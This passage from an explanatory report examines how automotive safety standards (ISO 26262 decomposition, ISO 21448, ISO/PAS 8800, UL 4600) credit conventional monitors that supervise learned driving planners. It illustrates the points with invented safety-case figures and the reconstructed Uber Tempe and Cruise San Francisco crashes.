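| Recordings contain no overturned lorries | Engineers trained the planner and tuned the monitor on the same recordings | Both dismiss the lorry as clutter | Limits derived from physics; separate test recordings |

Each of these causes defeats the claim until a countermeasure controls it, but some are much easier to control than others. Car makers have long experience with duplicate power supplies, clocks and processors. The processor overrun is also a case of interference, so ordinary partitioning can control it. Removing the camera or the map from the monitor is just as simple, but it may leave the monitor less able to tell a lorry from a bridge.

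The training assumptions are the most troublesome because they aren't part of any component, so an analyst who inspects wiring diagrams will not find them. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) shows how they can be found. It applied dependent failure analysis to driving networks and found two that shared a camera. It also examined two sets of labels for the same road lanes and found that someone had apparently made the second set by shifting the first by a constant distance. Any mistake in the first set was therefore also in the second, even though the project nominally had two sources of truth.

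Brakes are a different case because the planner and the monitor both depend on them, however the software is designed. The braking system therefore has to meet ASIL D itself, or include a backup that does the same job.

Part 9 accepts the planner and its monitor as sufficiently independent if the analysis finds no plausible cause of a joint failure, or if adequate measures control each cause it finds. It sets no maximum for the share of planner errors that the monitor may miss. An assessor therefore judges how thorough the analysis was, and does not need a measured rate of joint failure like those from the experiments on paired systems. Independence may also change after a car is sold, since a software update can introduce a new shared input. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vehicle checks the independence and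 diversity of its redundant subsystems while running, and configures its monitoring to match.

### Two driving systems in one Mercedes

In January 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA announced a production car with a similar layout, the new Mercedes-Benz CLA. An "end-to-end" AI model, trained to go from sensor data to driving decisions without separately programmed stages, handles the core driving. A conventional system runs in parallel, which NVIDIA says adds redundancy and keeps the car within defined safety limits. NVIDIA expected the version for city streets to reach American roads by the end of the year.

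Kani, who heads NVIDIA's automotive business, claims in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the two systems provide redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. Kani also reports that the operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to ASIL D, and that the testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems.

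NVIDIA has announced no ASIL for either driving system, so the pair cannot be assumed to be an example of D(D) + QM(D) in a car on sale. The ASIL D rating for DriveOS applies to the platform underneath them, which can run a badly trained model without any computing errors. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* for a neural network that controls an electric motor on an ASIL D chip. They say that ISO 26262 covers the hardware and software that run the model, but not failures caused by inadequate training data.

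The CLA also differs from the planner example because its system is at level 2, where the driver must watch the road at all times. The driver is a further safeguard, and a better controllability grade can bring some safety goals below ASIL D. NVIDIA's next step is the new Mercedes S-Class, whose architecture it describes as ready for level 4. At that level the car drives itself within a defined area without supervision, which removes part of the safety margin. The S-Class again combines end-to-end AI with parallel conventional systems.

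To decide whether the conventional system deserves credit, an assessor would need to know which sensors it shares with the AI, whether it also uses learned perception, and what determines which system has control. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the company's full driving software. If that evaluator chooses between the two systems, it serves as F3269's monitor and switch and would need the highest level of all.

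The design also goes against a 2017 recommendation by Salay and colleagues that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning. The standard relies on dividing software into components that people can inspect one by one, but any structure inside an end-to-end model can change arbitrarily with retraining. A parallel conventional system answers part of this concern because assessors can inspect that half, though the AI half is no easier to examine.

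### Errors with nothing broken

The main objection to relying on decomposition for learned functions is that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, and a learned planner can cause an accident without malfunctioning in the usual sense. Its processor, memory and software can all work as designed while the network mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. ISO states in the scope of Part 9 that the document does not address nominal performance.

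Salay and colleagues partly disagreed with it. In their view, a flaw in the training set or the learning algorithm is a fault like any other. It produces an incorrect output for some input, as most software faults do, so existing methods of failure analysis would apply. This argument has some merit, because a braking monitor that measures distance works regardless of why the planner failed to brake. The drone's fence monitor had the same advantage.

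The objection has more force against the monitor. Developing the monitor to ASIL D gives good evidence that its code matches its requirements, but not that the requirements cover every dangerous scene. Its designers may have chosen to ignore stationary radar echoes because bridges and road signs produce them constantly. The monitor would then ignore a stationary lorry too, as specified. If the planner misclassifies the same lorry as sky, both parts err together, although neither has a fault. A dependent failure analysis that looks only for faults would not find this case.

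Sari and Reuss therefore propose extending the analysis to technological shortcomings as well as failures. Their analysis covers the whole chain from the camera, radar and laser scanner to the algorithms that interpret the scene and decide what to do. For the planner example, an analyst would list the scenes that each sensor handles badly and look for overlaps. Cameras struggle in low sun and radar struggles with stationary objects, so the analyst would add a separate test for a stationary lorry in low sun.

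### The standards that cover such errors

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, that expose a weakness, and then test scenarios that contain them. Scholz and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 uses acceptance criteria where ISO 26262 uses ASILs.

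Under ISO 21448, a non-learned supervisor gets credit only for the risk reduction that the maker can demonstrate. Suppose the acceptance criterion is at most one collision with a stopped vehicle in ten million hours, and the planner misjudges a stopped vehicle once in 10,000 hours (both figures are invented). The supervisor may then miss no more than one in 1,000 of the scenes that the planner misjudges. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 such scenes without a miss. A test track or simulator can supply them much faster than ordinary driving, but only for triggering conditions already identified.

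This test is better than the one in Part 9 because it measures how the monitor handles the planner's own errors. It is also harder to pass, and a maker who wants both kinds of assurance has to do the work for each.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification for AI in road vehicles, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The specification covers the parts of development that ISO 26262 leaves out, including choosing and checking training data, testing a model's robustness, and monitoring after sale.

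*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the complete function and all its non-AI elements. In the planner example, the planner would come under ISO/PAS 8800 and the braking monitor under ISO 26262.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies after the designer has decided how much of the safety requirements to assign to the supervisor, leaving the rest to the AI system. It therefore has no table showing how far a supervisor reduces the requirements on the AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this assumption, arguing that nobody has done so for level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions and hand back to the driver on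 request.

Parts of ISO/PAS 8800 still apply to a planner at QM(D). Engineers derive its AI safety requirements partly from safety analyses and from weaknesses that appear in operation, so they would add requirements for a planner that keeps triggering the emergency brake. Monitors can supply evidence of such weaknesses. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes FAME, a monitor that acts as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and logs each intervention so that it can be traced to a safety goal for the purposes of ISO/PAS 8800.

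ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in all kinds of safety-related equipment, from cars to factory machines. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of standards, lists it among those published in 2024. TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by how far existing safety standards can handle the technology and by how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. The second scale runs from AI that makes the safety function's decisions to AI that has no effect on the function because it is adequately separated and its behaviour is adequately controlled.

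On the scale of closeness, the AI falls into one of the less demanding categories if a conventional supervisor performs the whole safety function and the AI cannot disturb it. TR 5469 also recognises an intermediate case in which the AI is outside the safety function but changes how often the supervisor has to act. The learned planner fits this case because each bad decision it makes requires the supervisor to brake.

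TR 5469 is a technical report that contains guidance but no requirements, so a maker cannot claim to comply with it. ISO and the IEC, its partner organisation for electrical standards, started work on a successor, TS 22440, to provide requirements as well as guidance and worked examples.

For the planner and its braking monitor, the documents compare as follows:

| Document | Errors it addresses | Credit for the monitor |
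|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | The planner may drop from D to QM if the two are independent |
| ISO 21448 | Weaknesses in functions that work as designed | Whatever reduction in risk the tests show |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Weaknesses in AI models and their data | None of its own; it accepts the division made earlier |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Failures of AI in or near a safety function | A less demanding category for a separated planner |

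### Apollo and the next edition

Salay and colleagues doubted that better training data alone would bring error rates low enough at high ASILs, so they recommended requiring fault tolerance. This could mean using pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, for example, or a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours from which the learned component must choose. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) then reviewed every requirement in the standard's software part and proposed new ones to fill gaps.

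A later case study suggests that the gaps were still there in working software. *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving* (Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues, 2023) assessed Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, for use on a Dutch motorway. The study derived 58 safety requirements for the part that interprets the surroundings, and Apollo's design met 38. It met every requirement on conventional software but failed most of those specific to machine learning. The study examined the design, not the car's behaviour on the road, so it does not establish how often Apollo would crash. The results help explain the appeal of QM(D), which lets a maker concentrate the proof on conventional software.

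ISO is revising the standard. The third edition will update the requirements for software development, according to UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, on supporting processes, on 14 October 2026, and began voting on the guidelines in Part 10 the same day. Part 9, which contains the rules on decomposition, was further behind in the spring, when ISO closed comments on its second working draft on 3 March. Until the new edition replaces it, the 2018 text remains in force and still allows a learned function at QM(D).

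## UL 4600: arguing that the whole vehicle is safe

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, covers the whole vehicle. It requires the maker to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Dividing every safety requirement correctly under ISO 26262 is not enough to show this, because the rules on decomposition deal with one requirement at a time and leave out errors that occur when nothing has broken.

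### What the maker has to argue

The safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. A second followed in March 2022. The third added driverless trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is still the latest, according to the web store of the American National Standards Institute.

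*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes UL 4600 as goal-based and explicitly non-prescriptive about the design process. The standard does not prescribe an architecture or a set of tests, and it gives no accident rate that a vehicle must achieve. Its 291 pages contain long lists of "prompt elements", matters that the safety case has to consider. The scope published by UL (2023) includes situations such as parking in a farm field among cows and hay bales, or driving past a burning building where a crowd has spilled into the road. UL calls the lists non-exhaustive and expects makers to add to them.

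The car does not have to cope with all of this. A maker may exclude a condition from the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the car is supposed to drive, but must then argue that the exclusion is safe. If a maker excludes snow, for example, it must show that a car caught in snow mid-journey can stop in its lane, and that this will happen rarely enough that the stopped cars do not add an unacceptable risk. ASTM F3269 requires a designer to keep the aircraft within its coverage, while UL 4600 also asks for an argument about what happens when an excluded condition occurs anyway.

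The standard leaves it to law and ethics to settle how much risk society should accept. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk as defined by the safety case, so whoever writes the case decides what "safe" means. A maker could set a lax target, argue soundly that the car meets it, and still conform to the standard, so someone outside the company has to judge the target.

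### Doer and checker

Autonomous vehicle engineers often call a low-assurance function and its high-assurance monitor a "doer/checker" pair. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting of UL 4600, has long promoted the pattern. In the motorway car used to illustrate ISO 26262, the learned planner is the doer and the braking monitor is the checker.

One doer/checker pair is rarely enough for a car. When the inspection drone's monitor rejects a command, the drone can hover, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. The maker can add a second doer, such as a simple program that steers the car to the hard shoulder. This program serves as the recovery function and needs either high assurance or its own checker.

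Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of argument templates for Dstl, the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence. One template covers a monitor around a component with machine learning and divides the monitor into three guards. On the motorway car they might work like this:

| Guard | What it could check | What it would miss |
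|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Fog, snow or roadworks outside the operating range | A lorry that the planner misreads on a clear day |
| Health | A dirty camera, a hot processor, late messages | A badly trained planner on healthy hardware |
| Behaviour | Whether the car can still stop in the distance ahead | A danger for which the guard has no rule, such as a van drifting in from the side |

Each guard covers some of the others' gaps, but the van gets past all three. The template therefore includes a separate claim that the guards together are sufficient, and the maker has to justify it.

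### An argument for the motorway car

In Adelard's notation, a safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. "The car is safe" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute, so the maker replaces it with a precise claim and then splits that into sub-claims. Side claims explain why the sub-claims together are enough to support the precise claim. An assessor looks for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold.

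A small part of the case for the motorway car could look like this (all the figures are invented):

- Top claim: within its operating range, the car hits an object ahead at most once in 100 million km.
  - Sub-claim 1: the planner heads for such a collision at most once in 100,000 km.
    - Evidence: error counts from simulation, test tracks and supervised driving, and a review of the training data.
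    - Defeater: most of the driving took place in summer, so the average conceals a much higher rate in fog.
  - Sub-claim 2: the monitor prevents at least 999 in 1,000 of those collisions.
    - Evidence: no misses in 3,000 scenes that the planner had misjudged, and records of development to ASIL D.
    - Defeater: the engineers had tuned the monitor on some of the same scenes.
  - Sub-claim 3: the car stays within its operating range, or stops safely if conditions change.
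    - Evidence: map limits, weather records and trials of emergency stops in snow.
    - Defeater: roadworks can appear overnight, before anyone updates the map.
  - Side claim: the 3,000 scenes are representative of the errors that the planner will make on the road.
    - Evidence: a dependent failure analysis, and a comparison of simulated errors with real ones.
    - Defeater: the simulator contains no overturned lorries, which both the planner and the monitor may dismiss as clutter.

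Multiplying the figures in the first two sub-claims (1/100,000 × 1/1,000) gives the top claim's one in 100 million, but the maker may multiply them only if the side claim of independence holds. Independence is therefore a claim in the safety case with its own evidence, and an assessor can challenge it like any other claim.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. Logs showing that the monitor had missed two lorries out of 500 would be strong evidence against sub-claim 2. An undercutting defeater only gives a reason for doubt. For example, a test on scenes that the engineers had already used for tuning doesn't show that the monitor is as good as the maker says, though it may be. The maker can answer this doubt by testing the monitor on 3,000 fresh scenes and adding the results to the case.

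Some doubts will remain, and there is no accepted way to quantify them. Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and expect assessors in many situations to judge qualitatively whether the remaining doubts matter.

A complete safety case must also cover harm the monitor causes. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risk of the whole vehicle. Suppose the monitor brakes needlessly once every 100,000 km and one in 500 of those stops causes a rear-end collision. The result is two rear-end collisions per 100 million km, twice as many as the top claim allows for objects ahead. The monitor is still well worth having, because the planner alone would be on course for 1,000 collisions over that distance. But a maker who reported only the top claim would leave out two-thirds of the vehicle's total collision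 risk.

### Credit has to come from the argument

Under UL 4600, the doer still needs scrutiny even when its checker is at ASIL D, which may surprise readers who know ASIL decomposition. The standard has no table of permitted combinations and gives a monitor no automatic credit. A maker may cite conformity with ISO 26262 as part of the case, including a planner at QM(D). But that rating describes how the engineers developed the planner, so an assessor can't tell from it how often the planner misjudges a lorry.

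The standard covers the learned function itself. Its scope includes the effects of incomplete or biased training data and of imprecise simulation models. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the draft that went to a vote before the first edition. Under that draft, a maker who claimed that a car's perception was good enough had to give at least its rates of false negatives (objects it missed) and false positives (objects it detected that were not there). The draft did not prescribe how to measure these rates.

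In the argument for the motorway car, evidence for sub-claim 1 reduces the testing that the monitor needs. Without that evidence, a cautious assessor might assume that the planner heads for a collision every 100 km. To meet the same top claim, the monitor could then miss only one collision in a million, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about three million scenes without a miss. With evidence that the planner errs once in 100,000 km, about 3,000 scenes would be enough.

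UL 4600 is stricter than F3269 about relying on people. F3269 allows a pilot to serve as the recovery function in some designs. UL 4600 treats the effectiveness of a human driver, supervisor or remote operator as out of scope, so a maker has no basis in the standard for claiming credit for one. UL gives the example of a car that should never hand over control to its occupant but does so with three seconds' warning. The attempted handover is in scope because the car has malfunctioned, but the standard does not cover whether three seconds is long enough for the occupant to react.

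### Measuring whether the case is still true

A safety case describes the car and its surroundings at one time, and both change. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements that show when a claim in the case has become false. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, which helped write the standard, list three things to check with SPIs: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the case are true, and whether the field data look as expected. When an indicator exceeds its limit, the manufacturer has to find the root cause, which may be in the training data or in an operating procedure.

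An obvious indicator for the motorway car is the number of missed interventions per million km, counting occasions when the monitor should have braked but did not. The safety case allows one in 100 million km, or 0.01 per million. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100,000 km a year should record about one miss a year. A single miss does not refute the claim. Koopman explains on the Safe Autonomy blog that one incident may be the one in 100 million that the maker allowed for, or part of a trend, and that distinguishing the two requires the history of the whole fleet. If the claim is true, four or more misses would occur in about 2% of years, so a fourth miss in a year is a strong warning, though there may have been four serious crashes by then.

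The maker can get an earlier warning by counting the monitor's necessary interventions. Under sub-claim 1, there should be at most ten per million km, or about 19 a week across the fleet. If a software update doubles the planner's error rate, the count rises to around 38 a week, which would almost never happen by chance. The maker can then withdraw the update within days, before there have been many extra errors for the monitor to miss.

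Misses are also hard to count because a monitor cannot log a danger it did not detect. The maker needs another source, such as crash reports or a slower, more careful analysis of recorded sensor data. That analysis may have blind spots too. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, observe that published examples of SPIs often do not state explicitly how the indicators contribute to safety. They propose "meta-SPIs" that track whether the indicators perform as expected. For the motorway car, the maker could insert known near misses into the recordings and count how many the analysis finds.

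### Who judges the case

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that experts within the development team assess the technical substance of a safety case, while an independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) records that the second edition renamed the team's part from "self-audit" to "self-assessment". The independent assessor's report states how far the case conforms to the standard but does not reveal the case's contents, and the maker need not publish the case.

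A UL 4600 assessment does not end with a certificate. "The only people that know about it are the people in the room," Koopman said of the assessor's approval in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

An assessor is independent if the people who want to sell the car cannot influence the verdict. For the work it regulates most strictly, ISO 26262 requires that the assessor come from a different department or organisation and not depend on the developers for management, resources or the authority to release the product.

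An assessor's independence is different from the independence of components. A disinterested assessor may approve a monitor that shares the planner's camera if nobody has noticed the connection, and an engineer whose bonus depends on the launch may correctly find that the monitor and planner share nothing. People can also have common causes of failure. If the developers and the assessor were all taught that radar detects stopped vehicles reliably, perhaps none of them will question it.

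UL 4600 divides the review awkwardly, because the assessor with the least to gain from a launch mainly checks that the argument is complete, while colleagues of the people who built the car judge whether it is right. An assessor could confirm that every prompt element is addressed and every claim is linked to a test report without asking whether the 3,000 scenes were adequate.

### Nimrod and Leveson's objection

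The best-known failure of a safety case involved an RAF Nimrod, an aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and QinetiQ had supported the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years, and the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

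Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method encourages this mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could cause harm, early enough to change the design. She also found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

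Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them shorter, and closely involving the people who operate the equipment in writing them. Defeaters answer Leveson more directly. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that assessors write a counter-case against the claim, which gives somebody the job of trying to prove that the car is dangerous. UL 4600's prompt elements make it harder to overlook a hazard that other engineers already know about, and its indicators can expose a false claim after the car goes on sale.

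These measures would have helped with the Nimrod, where anyone who read the documents could see the open hazards. They help less if the people who are free to object lack the time or knowledge to do so. UL 4600 lets the maker keep the safety case private, so outside engineers cannot offer defeaters of their own. These replies also leave Leveson's point about evidence unanswered, since none of them shows that industries with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar industries without them.

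### Safety cases in vehicle rules

UL 4600 is voluntary. So is ISO/TS 5083, the international guidance that ISO published in 2025 on developing and validating cars with level 3 and level 4 automation. As a technical specification, it binds a manufacturer only if a regulator or customer requires it.

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving that uses a safety case, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Makers will have to show that their system drives at least as safely as a competent human and poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that they must have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring and reporting how the cars perform in use. According to the session reports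 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely on these elements more than on strict pass/fail tests.

The regulation is not yet in force. The treaty process takes longer than the month or so that UN News expected. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 as UN Regulation No. 185. A parallel Global Technical Regulation applies in a country only after that country has written it into its own rules, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That is the route open to the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

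The American proposal is the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill with a part on driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard based on a safety case. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, the case would have to include descriptions of the main hardware and software, the operating range and the engineering methods. The case would also have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The manufacturer would then certify the vehicle itself. Sidley notes that this leaves open how regulators would judge whether a case is adequate. Most robotaxis and private cars are too light to come under the bill.

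Despite its title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports only a committee vote, which the bill won by 62 to 2 on 22 May. The full House had still not voted on it when *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) urged Congress to drop it after the November elections. Congress has extended the existing transport programmes to 11 December, according to *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026). The bill lapses if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Rick Larsen, the Democrat due to lead the House transport committee from then, wants to use its text as the starting point for the next bill.

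## Two road accidents in which the protective layer failed

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Both cars had protection that could have limited the harm. Uber had switched off the carmaker's emergency braking because it conflicted with Uber's own driving system, and Cruise's car performed a recovery manoeuvre that was dangerous in the situation that triggered it. Neither company had claimed credit under ASTM F3269, which is an aviation standard, so the accidents are not evidence against that standard. They are still useful because investigators reconstructed both events to within fractions of a second.

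### Tempe: an object with changing labels

Uber had fitted its driving system to a Volvo XC90 and put an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At 9:58 p.m., the car was traveling at about 44 mph (70 km/h) toward a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

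| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
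| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | System sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel |

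The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software discarded the object's earlier positions each time it changed the label, so it never built a record of somebody walking steadily across the road. It also could not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing like this.

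The emergency check relied on the same labels and predictions as the normal driving software, so the errors that kept the car from slowing early also delayed the emergency response. A monitor that tracked positions and ignored labels might have avoided this common-cause failure. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing between junctions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised system began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

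### A second without braking

Uber designed its system to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency. Uber called this "action suppression" and told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

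If the danger remained, the software calculated whether the car could still avoid the collision within two limits. Braking could not exceed 7 metres per second squared, and could not increase by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car could stop or slow enough within those limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. The car therefore did not brake hard when a crash was certain, even though hard braking could have made the crash less severe.

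Besides the delay, the slow build-up of braking force was a problem. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software detected the emergency. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the braking build up four times as fast and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. With the faster build-up, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph.

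Auto GCAS on the F-16 also acts late to avoid needless interventions, but its engineers left enough time for a full recovery. Uber did not base its delay on the distance the car needed to stop.

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes without cause may be hit from behind. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these, if any, followed needless braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show what would have happened at 45 mph.

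### Why Uber switched off Volvo's braking

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These worked when a person drove the car, but Uber's system deactivated them whenever it took control. Uber and Volvo gave investigators two reasons. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from two systems.

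Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The brakes would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to get past, and in the other three it hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's speed was also at the edge of the pedestrian function's design range, which extends to 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

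The conflict between the two systems could also be fixed. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set braking priorities. Volvo's protection then stayed on while Uber's system drove.

The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without replacing all its capabilities removed a layer of safety and increased the risk of testing on public roads. Switching it off broke no federal vehicle standard, because the standards did not require automatic emergency braking.

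### The operator as the remaining safeguard

Because Volvo's braking was off and Uber's own was restricted, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

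The Board also held Uber responsible for relying on this safeguard without doing enough to make it work. Research consistently finds that people supervise machines badly and miss more failures when failures are rare. Improving the driving software can therefore make its human monitor worse at catching failures, which does not happen with a monitor made of conventional code.

Uber already had evidence of the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although supervisors rarely checked the driver-facing cameras. In autumn 2017 it nevertheless went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, so a danger appearing at a random moment had about a one-in-three chance of coming while the operator was looking away. Some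 glances were short enough for the operator to recover, but the chance of missing a danger was still far above the one in 1,000 allowed for the motorway car's monitor in the UL 4600 example.

### What an analysis could have caught in Tempe

Uber and Volvo already knew that their systems interfered with each other, so they did not need a dependent failure analysis to discover it. But they had no adequate replacement for the protection they removed. A switch like the one in F3269 would have supplied the priority rule that the Volvo's brake module lacked.

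A coverage calculation like the one F3269 requires would also have exposed the gap. When Uber's system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it only sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. The designers would have had to restore Volvo's braking, strengthen their own, or openly rely on the operator. F3269 might have permitted relying on the operator, but that would have been hard to defend here because the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

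UL 4600, which appeared two years after the crash, would have required a safety case showing that the car was safe without relying on the operator. Uber's developmental system could not have supported that claim.

### San Francisco: moving off with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away from a traffic light side by side. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit the pedestrian, threw them into the robotaxi's lane and left the scene. Cruise (2024) later released a partly redacted analysis of the crash that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

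| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | Pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | Robotaxi's software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi moves off to pull over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
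| 8.8 | Robotaxi comes to rest about 20 feet further on, after reaching 7.7 mph |

The software had tracked the pedestrian for over half a minute but began to lose track after the Nissan's impact. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead, without identifying it. This simple check worked when the more sophisticated recognition failed, but it came late.

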